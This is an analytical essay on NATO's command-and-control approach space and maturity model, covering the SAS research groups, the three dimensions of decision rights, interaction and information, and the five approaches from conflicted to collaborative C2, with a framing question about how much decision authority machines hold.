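# NATO's C2 approach space and maturity model, and what they can say about the authority of machines

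## Command, control and the NATO research behind the model

Command and control, or C2, is the military term for directing many people and resources toward a purpose and keeping them on course as events change. An army might send every important decision up to a headquarters or leave most decisions to the officers on the spot. From the early 2000s, research groups working for NATO built a common way of describing such differences. They call each way of doing C2 a C2 approach and describe it by who holds which decision rights, who interacts with whom, and who has which information. One of the groups used this description to build a maturity model, which grades organizations in five levels, chiefly by the range of approaches they can use.

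The researchers had human organizations in mind, but software now makes some C2 decisions. Alberts (2017), an American defence researcher who had led much of the NATO work, wrote in *Agility, Automation, and Autonomy* that people who design or operate autonomous systems delegate decision rights to them, and that the consequences are poorly understood. If he is right, a scheme for describing coalitions of people may also help to locate the authority of machines.

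### Command and control as functions

The US Department of Defense defines C2 as "the exercise of authority and direction by a properly designated commander" over the forces assigned to a mission. Alberts and Hayes (2006), in *Understanding Command and Control*, thought this of little use for research. Under this definition, an observer can check that C2 exists by looking for the designated commander, but can judge its quality only by whether the mission succeeded. Success is a poor measure because a strong enemy can defeat a well-led force. Choosing the mission is also part of command, so a timid commander can succeed by picking an easy one.

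Alberts and Hayes therefore defined C2 by the functions it must perform. Someone or something must establish intent (the goal and the risks worth taking to reach it), settle roles and relationships, set rules and constraints, and monitor the situation and progress. They also included the leader's work of inspiring trust and training people, as well as finding resources. Command sets intent and the initial conditions, and control adjusts action as the situation changes.

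Their teaching example is a heated room. An occupant picks a temperature, which is command. A thermostat turns the heater on when the room cools to one preset temperature and off when it warms to another, which is control. In the equation for the room, T(t) = T(t − Δt) + ∂(t − Δt), the current temperature is the temperature one interval earlier plus any gain or loss since then. The gain or loss depends on the heating and cooling equipment, the room and the conditions outside. The equation is the same whether a switch or a caretaker applies the thresholds.

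Alberts and Hayes then give the occupants control of the heater, the fans and the windows. Several people now exercise control, their actions may cancel each other out, and they have to delegate, negotiate or collaborate to decide what conditions they want. This changes who performs the functions but not the functions themselves.

The functional definition doesn't specify who or what performs the function, so a thermostat can exercise some control. Whether a machine could also command depends on the definition of command. The main account of the maturity model, NATO's report *NATO NEC C2 Maturity Model*, published around 2010, gives three definitions in its glossary. The functional definition describes command as the establishment or emergence of a set of initial conditions, which a machine could in principle bring about. The military definition describes it as the exercise of lawful authority.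 The third, taken from the researchers Pigeau and McCann, describes it as the creative expression of human will, which a machine cannot provide. The glossary also reserves the word "commander" for a person. The model uses the functional definition, so it doesn't rule out a machine performing a command function, though it doesn't establish that a machine would do so well or lawfully.

### Entities, collectives and decision rights

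An entity is a participant that the analyst treats as one unit. An infantry platoon is an entity when a brigade staff marks it on the map with a single symbol, although it consists of about thirty people. The analyst chooses the scale. People make up teams, teams make up organizations, and organizations make up a coalition. The NATO researchers applied the same description at each level.

The NATO group's glossary defines an entity as an individual or a team, group or organization of any size, which seems to exclude machines. But it also defines information sharing as interaction between entities, and lists databases and fire-control programs as possible parties. The group probably did not think the point important at the time. By 2017, Alberts was writing explicitly of decision rights delegated to "non-human entities".

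A collective is the set of entities engaged in the same operation, whether or not they share a commander. After a flood, for example, an army engineer company, the local police and a foreign medical charity may all work in one town without a common commander. They still form a collective, because they are in the same place at the same time and the actions of each can help or hinder the others.

A decision right is the standing to make a given kind of decision and have others act on it. On a warship, the officer of the watch can order a change of course to avoid a collision without first asking the captain, and the helmsman obeys. The right covers one kind of choice in certain circumstances, so the same officer could not decide to take the ship to a different port. Under the definition the NATO group adopted from Alberts and Hayes, the holder of a decision right is whoever others accept as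 the authoritative source on that choice. Acceptance may rest on law, regulation or role, but also on practice, merit or force of personality. A decision right can therefore exist without any document that grants it, which will matter for software whose recommendations people have got used to following.

### Operations without a common commander

The researchers needed such abstract terms to describe operations in which military units worked beside civil agencies, host governments and aid bodies that did not have to obey them. Their case studies included the NATO-led forces in Bosnia in 1995–96 and in Kosovo in 1999–2000, and the relief efforts after the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004 and the Pakistan earthquake of 2005. The same difficulty can arise inside one country. When Hurricane Katrina struck the United States in 2005, the Coast Guard and the Louisiana National Guard ran separate rescue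 efforts in parallel, and the storm had knocked out much of the communications equipment that rescuers needed. A chart of either chain of command would have been accurate, but it would not have shown what passed between the two, which was what an analyst most wanted to know.

NATO's maturity-model report calls such operations complex endeavours. They have several interdependent chains of command, or participants whose priorities conflict or who see the situation differently in important ways. Their effects also spread across military, economic and social life, so nobody can reliably predict the results of a given action. Because the participants are varied, no single one is in charge of the whole operation.

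Older research on C2 offered limited help here. One tradition, drawing on control theory, described the work of a headquarters as a cycle of monitoring the situation, understanding it, devising courses of action, choosing one, issuing guidance and watching the results. Another studied how people make decisions, alone and in small groups. Both focused on a headquarters or a decision maker and gave little attention to how organizations answering to different authorities dealt with one another. In a 1995 book on peace operations, Alberts and Hayes had already proposed unity of purpose as a more realistic principle than unity of command. For similar reasons, the maturity-model group wrote of "command intent" where officers would normally write "commander's intent". It also considered dropping the term "command and control" because aid workers and business people associate it with rigid hierarchy,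 but kept it for the title of the model.

The model depends only on the observation that some operations have no common commander but still have to be coordinated. It does not depend on the report's larger story, in which the relatively predictable battles of an Industrial Age give way to the unpredictable endeavours of an Information Age. That story simplifies the history, as coalitions with quarrelling leaders are far older than computer networks.

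### Network-enabled capability

The other impulse behind the research was technology. In November 2002 a NATO board agreed that the alliance should adapt two national programmes to its needs, American network-centric warfare and British network-enabled capability. NATO adopted the British name. Network-enabled capability (NEC) means fighting and working through widely shared information, and the argument for it is a chain of claims that NATO's *Exploring New Command and Control Concepts and Capabilities* (2006) presents as the intellectual foundation of the changes under way in the alliance and its member states.

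The chain begins with robust networks between the participants, which lead them to share information more widely. Each participant then becomes more aware of the situation, and several come to see it in a similar way, which the researchers call shared awareness.

Shared awareness in turn permits self-synchronization, in which entities coordinate among themselves without central direction. For example, two infantry companies might follow each other's positions on a common display and both understand the operation's purpose. If one halts and leaves a gap in the line, the other can move to cover it before any headquarters issues an order. The last claim in the chain is that forces able to coordinate this way become far more effective and also more agile.

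Alberts rightly describes these tenets as "a set of linked hypotheses", since any link can fail while the others hold. A network does little for an agency that withholds its information, so the maturity-model report recommends that organizations move from "need to know" to "need to share". Two staffs with identical data may still interpret it differently because their experience and cultures differ. Self-synchronization is the most demanding, as it requires a consistent understanding of intent, good information, competence at every level of the force, and trust in peers, superiors and equipment. Without these, a shared picture may only lead people to take conflicting actions more quickly.

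Early advocates pointed to the US Navy's Cooperative Engagement Capability, a working network that merges data from several sensors so that a ship can engage a target beyond its own line of sight. It is decent evidence for the first half of the chain, at least where engineers have designed every component to exchange data with the rest, but much weaker evidence that an armoured brigade and a relief agency would coordinate themselves if they had a common map. In the 2006 report, the researchers called their own work on team behaviour, which includes shared awareness and self-synchronization, incomplete and relatively immature. They added that nobody had yet worked out which variables strengthen or weaken the links.

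### The research groups and the standing of their reports

A series of groups carried out the research, most of them named after NATO's Studies, Analysis and Simulation (SAS) panel. RSG-19, which became SAS-002 in 1998, wrote a code of best practice for assessing C2 in combat. SAS-026 extended the code to peacekeeping, disaster relief and similar operations in 2002. SAS-050 worked from 2003 to 2005 and produced a conceptual reference model of C2. SAS-065 started in 2006 and spent about three years on the maturity model. SAS-085 then developed numerical measures for the three dimensions and tested hypotheses about C2 agility, the capability to adopt and carry out a suitable C2 approach as missions and circumstances change. The International C2 Institute's *NATO Research Projects* also lists SAS-104's report, *C2 Agility: Next Steps*, and a final report from SAS-143.

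The maturity model drew much of its material from the C2 Conceptual Reference Model. SAS-050 gathered over 300 variables that might matter to C2, ranging from the accuracy of information to a person's tolerance of ambiguity. By the time of the maturity-model report, the researchers had also recorded more than 3,000 relationships among them. That is roughly 3 per cent of the possible directed pairs, and SAS-050 had chosen relationships it judged important. The variables form a hierarchy. "Quality of information", for example, breaks down into composite variables, and these into low-level ones that an observer can measure. Some low-level variables directly influence many others, such as training, which influences about fifty.

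The model is a checklist for people who design studies and experiments, and it cannot generate predictions. *C2 Conceptual Reference Model Version 2.0*, by Eggenhofer-Rehart, Barath and colleagues, contains tables from which an analyst could in principle identify an organization's C2 approach, using the accuracy, completeness and timeliness of its information, among other things. Every answer cell is blank because the research needed to fill them in had not yet been done, so the model was still far from being a measuring instrument.

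All these reports are research, not doctrine, and they do not bind commanders. The SAS panel belonged to NATO's Research and Technology Organisation, whose job was to promote joint studies and give advice, and the groups' members came largely from defence laboratories, universities and contractors. SAS-065 openly disagreed with the alliance's official definition of C2, arguing that its assumptions do not hold in complex endeavours. Outside reviewers from several countries, including serving officers, examined a draft of the maturity model at a two-day meeting in Washington, and the group reported that a number of member nations were already applying the model.

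The group behind this work was small, though. Alberts co-wrote the 1999 book that set out network-centric warfare, and he chaired both SAS-050 and SAS-065. He and Hayes wrote the books from which the reports take many of their definitions, and Hayes was responsible for integrating the case studies that SAS-065 used to validate the model. This doesn't make the findings wrong, but the people who proposed the hypotheses also played a large part in weighing the evidence for them, so agreement between the NATO reports should count for less than agreement between independent teams.

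## The three dimensions of a C2 approach

The NATO researchers treat the allocation of decision rights, the patterns of interaction and the distribution of information as three scales. They usually draw these as three edges of a cube, the C2 approach space, in which each point stands for one way of doing C2. The 2006 version of the cube describes a single organization, such as an army. SAS-065 later adapted it to collectives and changed what the first scale measures, although the drawing looks almost the same.

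Both versions aim to describe how an organization works in practice, even where that differs from its regulations. In *Understanding Command and Control*, Alberts and Hayes wanted the position "where an organization operates, not where they think they are". Tradition, culture and the level of training can make the actual allocation of decision rights differ from the official one, and people can use informal relationships to share information that no procedure tells them to share. An army also seldom has just one position. Its intelligence branch may work quite differently from its logistics branch, and a force may need to work differently once a crisis becomes a war. Alberts and Hayes therefore thought of an organization as occupying one or more regions of the cube.

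### Decision rights in a single organization

The first scale runs from a single actor holding every decision right to every actor having an equal right in every decision. NATO's SAS-050 report labels the ends "unitary" and "peer-to-peer". Large organizations don't reach either end, and real armies lie well inside both. Alberts and Hayes mention the regimes of Stalin and Hitler as the usual examples of total centralization, but doubt that either man could personally control everything all the time. Even democracies fall short of peer-to-peer, because they elect representatives to make most decisions.

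An army moves toward the peer-to-peer end when its commanders delegate decisions. A brigade commander who used to prescribe each battalion's route and timetable might instead assign an objective and let the battalion commanders work out how to reach it. Several successful twentieth-century armies gave orders of this kind, though Alberts and Hayes judged that none of the doctrines they studied went far enough to count as self-synchronizing. Small special-forces teams go further. They plan a mission together, criticize one another's plans, rehearse, and spread tactical decisions through the team.

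To self-synchronize, members need competence, trust and an understanding of intent as well as permission. According to Alberts and Hayes, they must also know the possible courses of action and the circumstances that call for each.

The scale combines many kinds of decision rights into a single value. For any actor, NATO's SAS-050 distinguished the decisions it must make, those it may make in some circumstances, those in which it takes part without dominating, and those it may not make at all. For instance, using certain weapons may need approval from a particular level of command. The group also counted the right to determine that there is a decision to make. An army that lets junior officers choose their routes but reserves the decision to open fire is hard to rank against one that does the reverse.

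Comparing C2 with organization theory raises a similar difficulty. *Toward Harmonizing Command and Control with Organization and Management Theory* (Alberts and Nissen, 2009) matches the three C2 dimensions with variables that the management scholar Henry Mintzberg used to classify organizations, but describes the match as partial. Three of Mintzberg's variables correspond to the allocation of decision rights: centralization, vertical specialization (how little control people have over their own work) and horizontal specialization (how narrow their jobs are). A medical practice, which is a professional bureaucracy in Mintzberg's scheme, illustrates one limit of the match. Its centralization and vertical specialization are low, but its horizontal specialization is high. The doctors control their own work, which suggests broadly distributed rights, but each decides only within a narrow specialty,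 which suggests the opposite.

### Patterns of interaction in a single organization

The second scale runs from fully hierarchical to fully distributed. At the hierarchical end, according to Alberts and Hayes, each actor can talk to only one or two others, such as a superior and a subordinate, over low-capacity links, and their systems work together poorly. At the distributed end, every entity has a high-capacity digital link to every other, they all understand one another, and they can collaborate continuously.

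Traditional armies lie toward the hierarchical end. In the US military, official letters go to a unit's commanding officer even when a specialist further down needs them, and an "attention" line names the specialist. Separate radio networks for command, artillery, aircraft and logistics add parallel hierarchies with few connections between them.

More links move an organization along this scale only if people can use them. Alberts and Hayes look at reach, meaning the number and variety of participants, and at the quality of the interactions, which depends partly on the medium. An unreliable radio supports much poorer interaction than a video conference with a shared map. Even with an excellent connection, two staffs may use the same word for different things or not want to cooperate. Frequency is a poor guide by itself, because frequent contact does not make a force less hierarchical. According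 to NATO's SAS-050 report, a tightly centralized force may interact continuously during a crisis, but along lines that doctrine lays down.

At the far end of the scale, each of n people has a link to every other. This takes n(n − 1)/2 links, which is 45 for ten people and 499,500 for a thousand. Alberts and Hayes call this endpoint impractical for a large military organization, because the network would soon exhaust the available bandwidth and leave its members with far more possible interactions than they could attend to.

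A few pages later they place a different structure at the far end, as the richest and most resilient. In small groups, everyone connects to everyone. These groups form clusters in which a few members provide links to other clusters, and a few heavily connected hubs shorten the path between any two people in the organization. They add that this hybrid does not yet exist. It has far fewer links than the fully connected network, so counting links can't show where an organization stands on this scale. A large force that pruned its links to approach the hybrid would move toward the endpoint by this account and away from it by the earlier one.

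### Distribution of information in a single organization

NATO's SAS-050 labelled the ends of the third scale tight control and broad dissemination, the latter meaning that every actor has access to every item of information. Alberts and Hayes illustrate tight control with an old company mainframe, which held all the data while a central authority decided what each user could see. At the other end, a network keeps copies of the data in several places and gives everyone access to all of it.

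Movement along the scale often comes from changing who chooses what information to pass on. Traditionally, the originator decides what to send, to whom and how often. Engineers who designed C2 systems this way listed who needed which information in which circumstances and built the links to suit, which in effect also determined who would go without. If the originator instead posts the information where anyone with a legitimate need can find it, people whose need the originator never foresaw can get it too. However, they must know that it exists and have the tools and skill to search for it, so people with broad formal access may still get little information.

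Having access to information also differs from having the information one needs. NATO's maturity-model report defines the distribution of information by need, as the extent to which each participant has available the information its tasks require. Ranking organizations by access can give the opposite order from ranking them by need. Alberts and Hayes give the example of a terrorist group with very simple requirements, which may be well informed for its purposes although it knows little. A coalition fighting insurgents may have vastly more information and still lack much of what it needs. Need is the better measure for judging C2, because sending every fuel report to every medic would widen access without helping anyone. However, measuring by need is more work, because the analyst has to know what each task requires before scoring anything.

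NATO's SAS-050 report places what it calls classic C2 in a small area in the corner where decision rights are unitary, interactions are hierarchical and information is tightly controlled. The edge organization, which spreads all three widely, is in the opposite corner. These placements apply only to the single-organization version of the space.

### The three scales for a collective

In a complex endeavour, each entity already has its own way of doing C2 internally. NATO's SAS-065 wanted to describe how the entities work together, or fail to, so it reinterpreted all three scales. The first measures how far the entities have given up their own decision rights for the benefit of the whole endeavour. The second covers only interactions between entities, and the third covers information across them.

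| Dimension | Single organization: near end | Single organization: far end | Collective: near end | Collective: far end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allocation of decision rights | Unitary: one actor holds all rights | Peer-to-peer: all actors have equal rights | None: each entity keeps its own rights | Broad allocation to the collective |
| Patterns of interaction | Fully hierarchical | Fully distributed | Tightly constrained | Unconstrained |
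| Distribution of information | Tight control | Broad dissemination | None between entities | Broad |

The change to the first scale can turn a low score into a high one for the same force. Suppose three battalions are building flood defences under one headquarters, which decides where each works, when it moves and what equipment it gets. As a single organization, the force scores low on decision rights because the headquarters holds nearly all of them. If the battalions are treated as separate entities in a collective, the force may score high, because each has given up almost every right to choose its own work to a common authority that exercises those rights for the whole operation. If the headquarters disappeared and each battalion did as it pleased, the collective score would fall to nothing, even though the force as a whole had become much less centralized.

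The near corner of the cube therefore means strict central command for a single organization, but no common C2 at all for a collective. Alberts and Nissen present both readings of the first scale side by side and use the labels "none" and "broad" for each. In an organization, "none" means that no authority is delegated, while in a collective it means that every entity retains whatever rights it has. They rightly say that the language needs tailoring to the application. Readers learn very little from a description of a force as "low on decision rights" unless they know which version of the scale is meant.

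The far end of the collective scale is also ambiguous. Allocating a right to the collective means that an entity has given it up, but does not specify who then exercises it. That could be one headquarters, a committee, or whichever member is best placed at the time. NATO's maturity-model report evidently describes the last of these at the far corner, where it refers to the broadest possible distribution of rights and says that entities keep their rights even when a few of them appear to be making the decisions. Alberts and Nissen describe the same end as entities being willing to give up significant sovereignty.

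The two descriptions are compatible if each entity lets others sometimes decide matters it used to decide alone, and gains a similar say in theirs. But they involve two quantities: how much the entities have ceded, and how widely the collective distributes what it has received. The three battalions would score high on the first and low on the second. A single scale can't record both, so the analyst should report them separately.

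The first dimension covers the decision rights that entities actually exercise. According to NATO's SAS-065, the allocation of these rights may be explicit or implicit, or it may emerge from behaviour. After an earthquake, for example, relief agencies might sign an agreement that one of them will schedule flights into the only usable airstrip, which would be an explicit allocation. Or they might start following the timetable of the agency that has a working radio there. That agency's decisions would then determine when the others' supplies arrive, even though nobody had granted it the right to schedule flights.

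Later in the same report, a commentary on the table of approaches describes the first dimension more narrowly, as rights that entities have "explicitly ceded or transferred to the collective", either through an earlier agreement, as in NATO, or through negotiation on the spot. This wording would cover the signed agreement but not the habit of following the timetable. The broader definition fits the model better, because the table describes rights at the far end as "not explicit" and self-allocated, and the narrower wording would exclude the approach that the group placed there.

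### Dependence between the dimensions

The three dimensions are not independent, although drawing them as the axes of a cube suggests that they are. NATO's SAS-065 acknowledges this in a footnote to its drawing. The allocation of decision rights influences the patterns of interaction, and both partly determine how information is distributed. Alberts and Hayes had already called the cube "something of a distortion" and offered a second diagram, a waterfall with decision rights at the top.

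In a headquarters, for example, whoever has authority over the communications network can decide which units it connects and who may access which data. The units then interact through those connections, and over weeks their interactions determine who knows what.

Later factors in the waterfall also influence earlier ones. When an enemy ambushes a company, the company's commander knows of the danger before headquarters does. In most modern armies, the commander may depart from the plan at once and report afterward. If the action goes beyond the existing guidance, it changes who holds the decision rights. NATO's SAS-050 concluded that the three factors reinforce one another over time and are "far from independent".

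Dimensions that depend on each other can still reasonably be drawn as a cube, just as a doctor can plot height and weight at right angles. But the cube becomes misleading when someone treats the distance between two points as the amount of difference between two C2 approaches. The usual formula for distance is d = √(Δr² + Δp² + Δi²), where Δr, Δp and Δi are the differences in decision rights, patterns of interaction and distribution of information.

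Suppose an analyst scores each scale from 0 to 1 and a force starts at 0.2 on all three. Its commander delegates more decisions, which raises the first score to 0.6. Subordinates then talk to their neighbours more, which raises the second to 0.5, and so learn more, which raises the third to 0.4. The formula gives a distance of about 0.54, compared with 0.4 for the delegation alone. The extra distance comes entirely from the consequences of the decision to delegate, but the formula counts it as further change of the same kind.

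The formula also assumes that a step of 0.1 means the same thing everywhere on a scale and across all three scales. The labels only establish an order. "Unitary" is more centralized than "peer-to-peer", but the definitions give no way to convert an amount of delegation into an equivalent amount of extra conversation. Until researchers supply units, an analyst can say that one force delegates more than another and shares less information, but has no basis for saying that it is twice as far from a third force as the other is.

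The dependence between the dimensions also matters for experiments. NATO's SAS-050 report treats the variables behind a position in the cube as controllable, meaning that an experimenter can set them and observe the results. But an experimenter who gives subordinates more decision rights, and leaves them free to communicate, will probably change the other two dimensions too. If the group then performs better, the improvement may come from the new rights, the extra contact or the better information. To separate these effects, the experimenter has to hold the network and the information fixed, which makes the group less like a real force.

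The dependence may also explain why most of the cube is empty. Alberts and Nissen plotted the five approaches that SAS-065 had named, and these lie roughly along the diagonal between two opposite corners, leaving the other six corners empty. Alberts and Nissen suggest that relatively few approaches may be workable. The plot is weak evidence for this, because the researchers chose which approaches to define and where to put them. Alberts and Nissen also recommend exploring the empty regions.

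A force would lie off the diagonal if its headquarters shared information widely but kept decision rights to itself, for example by broadcasting a live map to every vehicle while making every significant decision. Subordinates might in time start acting on what they see, which would move the force back toward the diagonal, but a strict commander could probably prevent this for a long while. An analyst therefore can't infer how decision rights are allocated from how much information people share.

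### The dimensions as linked networks

Alberts has also restated the three dimensions as a composite of linked networks. One network consists of decision makers, another of information sources, and a communications network connects them. This extends the remark in *Understanding Command and Control* that patterns of interaction are networks.

The main benefit of the network description is that an analyst can trace how the dimensions depend on one another. Suppose an artillery commander has the right to fire on a target, a drone has recorded the target's position, and the radio link between them has failed. A score for the whole force would barely change, because thousands of other links still work. The network description shows where the fault is. No path connects the drone to the commander, so the commander's right to fire is useless for the moment. The same method shows which decisions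 would stop if a particular relay or data store failed.

It can also distinguish forces that have the same average position. Suppose two forces have equal numbers of people and links, but one has its links spread at random and the other has most of them running through a few hubs. Alberts and Hayes report that networks built around hubs carry messages between members in only a few steps and survive most losses well, but that an enemy who can identify the hubs can do serious damage. Random networks with few links take longer to carry a message and can break into fragments after modest losses. A commander would want to know which kind of network the force has, and a point in the cube doesn't show this.

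Drawing the networks takes much more data, because an analyst has to identify the decision makers and sources, establish who can reach whom, and repeat the exercise as the operation changes. The links also don't show who holds which decision rights. A line between two officers, or between an officer and a machine, shows that they can communicate, but the analyst needs orders, interviews or observed behaviour to establish whether one accepts the other's decisions.

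## The five C2 approaches, from conflicted to edge

NATO's SAS-065 group marked off five regions of the collective C2 approach space and named them conflicted, de-conflicted, coordinated, collaborative and edge C2. It could have chosen more or fewer, but it wrote that organizations have used each of the five in practice. The names describe only relations between entities, so a strictly hierarchical army may be part of a conflicted collective one year and a coordinated one the next.

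An invented example helps to compare the five approaches. A river has flooded and cut a valley in two. One foreign contingent has boats and engineers, another has helicopters, and a relief agency runs shelters and has doctors and food. The three have no common superior. The table gives the group's values for each approach, slightly reworded.

| Approach | Decision rights given to the collective | Interaction between entities | Information each entity has | What the links cluster around |
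|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicted | None | None | Only its own | Each entity separately |
| De-conflicted | Enough to establish constraints | Very limited, sharply focused, episodic | Its own, plus constraints and boundaries | Entities |
| Coordinated | Enough for a coordination process and linked plans | Limited, focused, periodic | Its own, plus the coordinated areas and functions | Mostly entities, some shared tasks |
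| Collaborative | Enough for a collaborative process and a shared plan | Broad, continuous or nearly so | Its own, plus all areas of collaboration | Mostly shared tasks, some entities |
| Edge | Not explicit; entities allocate them among themselves as events require | Unlimited, as required | Access to everything available and relevant | The tasks and objectives of the whole endeavour |

The group assumed that entities are willing to do what their approach requires. If entities agree to share a plan and then withhold information, the group counts this as a failure to implement the approach. The values therefore describe each approach working as intended and leave out much of what makes coalitions difficult.

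### Conflicted C2

In conflicted C2, the entities have no collective aim. Each entity directs its own people, keeps all its decision rights and knows only what it has found out for itself. A diagram of who talks to whom would show one cluster for each entity and no lines between the clusters. Despite the name, the entities need not be hostile to one another, or even know the others exist.

On the first morning in the valley, both contingents send rescuers to the same large village while a smaller one waits. The engineers then cut through an embankment to drain a town, and the water covers the road the agency was using to bring in food. SAS-065 expected interference like this to make the entities achieve less together (V) than the sum of what each entity i could achieve with the valley to itself (vᵢ), so that V < Σvᵢ. The group didn't propose units for either side, so the inequality expresses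 an expectation and not a measurement.

Conflicted C2 may be suitable when interference is unlikely, would do little harm, and would take a lot of resources to prevent. Sometimes politics or lack of time leaves no alternative, as in the first hours after a tsunami. The group rated the response to Hurricane Katrina's landfall, when responders lost their communications, as conflicted on every measure it used.

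Later in the same report, however, the group writes that conflicted C2 "must, by definition, be seen as unsuccessful". This is compatible with the earlier remark only if "unsuccessful" describes the collective C2, which doesn't exist, and not the relief work, which may go reasonably well without it. An analyst who also called the relief work unsuccessful by definition would be assuming that uncoordinated efforts fail, and so could not use their failure as evidence that coordination helps.

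Leaving conflicted C2 takes little equipment. The entities have to identify where they may get in each other's way and agree on constraints or boundaries to prevent it. A few people from each entity, with a map and a working radio, could do this in the valley. They would exchange only what the others need to know about the boundaries.

### De-conflicted C2 and the first break

In de-conflicted C2, the entities try to avoid harming one another's work by dividing up the problem by place, function, time or level of command. The contingents might make the river their boundary, with the boats working to the east and the helicopters to the west. The agency might run all the shelters, and its lorries might have sole use of the only surviving bridge until noon. Once these divisions are agreed, the three need to talk only when a boundary causes trouble. Eggenhofer-Rehart and colleagues note that in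 a combat zone, such limited exchanges help prevent accidents like troops firing on their own side.

Partners with very different abilities can work this way. The agency doesn't need military radios, and its managers don't need to understand how a contingent's staff makes plans. Most information still travels up and down within each entity. The group expected V to approach Σvᵢ at best, since the entities no longer interfere with one another but don't yet help one another.

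De-confliction suits stable problems that the entities can divide cleanly. NATO's report distinguishes complicated situations, which have many parts that interact predictably, from complex ones, in which some parts are poorly defined and outcomes are uncertain. De-confliction can cope with complicated situations. For example, clearing debris from two hundred separate streets is a large job, but work on one street has little effect on the next.

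This approach fails where the contingents' responsibilities meet. Each contingent may assume that the other is responsible for families stranded on an island in the river. If the river shifts and the boats can no longer reach half the eastern villages, the entities have to negotiate a new division, which the group expected to be cumbersome and slow.

An opponent can also exploit a boundary. In Bosnia, NATO's military force and its civilian partners kept their functions apart, and the force refused to do police work even though the civilians had too few police. People who wanted to wreck the peace agreement repeatedly took advantage of the gap. In Kosovo a few years later, NATO troops helped with policing.

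Even a clean division of work may achieve little if nobody knows where help is needed. Pakistan's government adopted de-confliction after the 2005 earthquake, and SAS-065 rated the search-and-rescue phase as de-conflicted on all three dimensions. But it rated that phase no more effective than it would expect under conflicted C2, because the participants had no common picture of what had happened.

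The group drew a gap in the cube between conflicted and de-conflicted C2, although de-conflicted C2 lies close to the origin. The gap separates having no collective C2 from having some. It is less clear what an entity gives up by crossing it. According to the report, the entity gives up the freedom to act without constraints, and so delegates the decision rights that de-confliction requires.

The group had taken a different view in an earlier paper, *Description of Maturity Levels for NNEC C2* (NNEC stands for NATO network-enabled capability). It held that de-confliction requires no change in decision rights, because an entity that decides to stay on its own side of the river already had the authority to decide where to work.

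The two views differ when the helicopter contingent wants to cross. If it may cross whenever its commander changes plans, it has only announced its intentions and has kept all its rights. If it first needs the others' agreement, it has given up a right. Under either arrangement, everyone could stay on their own side all week, so an analyst would have to ask the contingents what they had agreed to.

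### Coordinated C2

Coordinated C2 requires the entities to have a limited common intent and to link their separate plans and actions. To do this, they need a regular coordination process, enough communications to support it, and the right people present. They still exchange information on a need-to-know basis and decide in advance who will receive what.

The aim is to make the entities' actions support one another. In the valley, staff from all three now meet every morning and evening. The boats bring evacuees to a landing place at ten o'clock, a helicopter lifts out the badly injured soon after, and the agency has a shelter ready for the rest. Each entity still writes its own plan, but the boat contingent can no longer move the ten o'clock landing on its own, because the collective now decides how the plans link.

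The entities also begin to pool resources that none of them owns, such as access to roads and bridges or surveillance from a higher headquarters. They don't yet lend each other their own vehicles and fuel.

Coordinated C2 lies much further out than de-conflicted C2 on the interaction and information axes, but only a little further on decision rights. The earlier paper was inconsistent about this, since it held that coordination, too, requires no change in the distribution of decision rights, but gave the approach a small extent along that axis. The final report is clearer because it specifies that the entities have handed over decisions about links.

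Most conversations still take place within each entity, but a few small groups now form around joint tasks like the landing. SAS-065 expected V to exceed Σvᵢ because an injured evacuee who reaches a doctor quickly benefits from work that no single entity could have done.

The approach suits problems that the entities can divide into parts that affect one another to a limited extent. Its main drawback is planning time, which may grow with the number and nature of the links between the parts. Suppose each of the three entities plans five actions for the day, and any action may depend on any action of another entity. Each of the three pairs of entities has 25 possible links, which makes 75 in all. A fourth entity with five actions would make six pairs and 150 possible links. Most of these wouldn't matter, but the staff have to find the ones that do. When the boats are an hour late, they also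 have to work out who else is now waiting. The group therefore described the collective process as slow and reactive, with its agility limited to the functions that the entities coordinate.

Germany's response to the Elbe flood of 2002 is a real example. The fire departments, police forces, district authorities, armed forces and federal relief agency mostly kept to their assigned roles, but recognized when they had to work together. SAS-065 rated their C2 as coordinated on every measure except adaptability. It rated that as de-conflicted because the agencies had made such detailed arrangements that they found them hard to change. Their C2 was adequate for a flood of that size, and people received the help they needed.

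The official system had no prepared way to include non-governmental organizations, though, and the group rated the links with them as conflicted. The response therefore involved two approaches, even though its overall rating was "coordinated".

### Collaborative C2 and positive control

Collaborative C2 replaces linked plans with one shared plan. The entities must develop common intent, shared understanding and trust, write the shared plan together, and prepare their own supporting plans in parallel. They need compatible equipment, procedures and vocabulary, and everyone needs access to a common working environment. They now share information because others may need it, and they change who receives what as the work develops.

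The aim is to gain much more from working together than coordination can offer. In the valley, the three entities agree on a single evacuation plan and form a mixed team for each town. Each team has several boats and a doctor, and can call on one of the helicopters. The contingents also share their fuel and spare parts. A boat crew now talks at least as much to its team's doctor as to its own headquarters, so the diagram of links shows clumps around towns comparable to those around entities.

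The entities give up a great many decision rights to reach this point. The boat contingent, for example, can't withdraw its crews from a town just because it would prefer to use them elsewhere. But once the plan exists, the collective delegates some of those rights back to them. Each entity develops its own supporting plan and adjusts it directly with the others as conditions change. A team may therefore have more day-to-day freedom than it had under coordinated C2, as long as it follows the shared plan.

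SAS-065 expected V to be much larger than Σvᵢ. Planning may also be faster than under coordinated C2, because the entities plan in parallel from a common base. They also pool their risks, so a contingent whose boats break down can rely on the others. The approach suits problems that nobody can fully divide. Rescuers emptying a flooded hospital, for example, need boats, aircraft and doctors at the same time, and may have to stop if any one of these is missing.

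The group mentions fewer weaknesses here than for the simpler approaches, but interdependence is an obvious one. If the agency's donors object to its work with foreign troops and it withdraws, every team loses its doctor. Under de-conflicted C2, the contingents would lose the shelters but could carry on with their rescues.

Leaders may also agree on a plan that their organizations can't follow closely. In Aceh, after the 2004 tsunami, senior officers from several countries worked together well enough for SAS-065 to rate the military effort as collaborative on all three dimensions. But their units still worked mainly within their own national structures, and the group rated the detailed pattern of links as only coordinated. Some boundaries also remain. When British officers tried a similar form of organization in a wargame, the gaps moved from between geographical sectors to between tasks,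 and the officers had trouble establishing who was responsible for supply and for guarding the rear.

Collaborative C2 may involve what the group calls positive control. A superior is informed of direct exchanges between subordinates and their peers in other entities, and intervenes only when an exchange would conflict with higher, more strategic requirements. For example, a doctor in one town might ask the helicopter crew assigned to another for an urgent flight. The crew agrees, and the request appears on a log that the helicopter contingent's commander can read. The commander intervenes only if the flight would leave the hospital without an aircraft that afternoon.

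Under positive control, the flight goes ahead unless the commander objects, rather than waiting for approval as it would under the usual chain of command. This saves time and lets people who know the local situation make arrangements among themselves, while the commander keeps final authority. In a collective with no common commander, several superiors may hold such a veto. For example, the agency's director could stop the doctor from going, and the contingent's commander could stop the helicopter.

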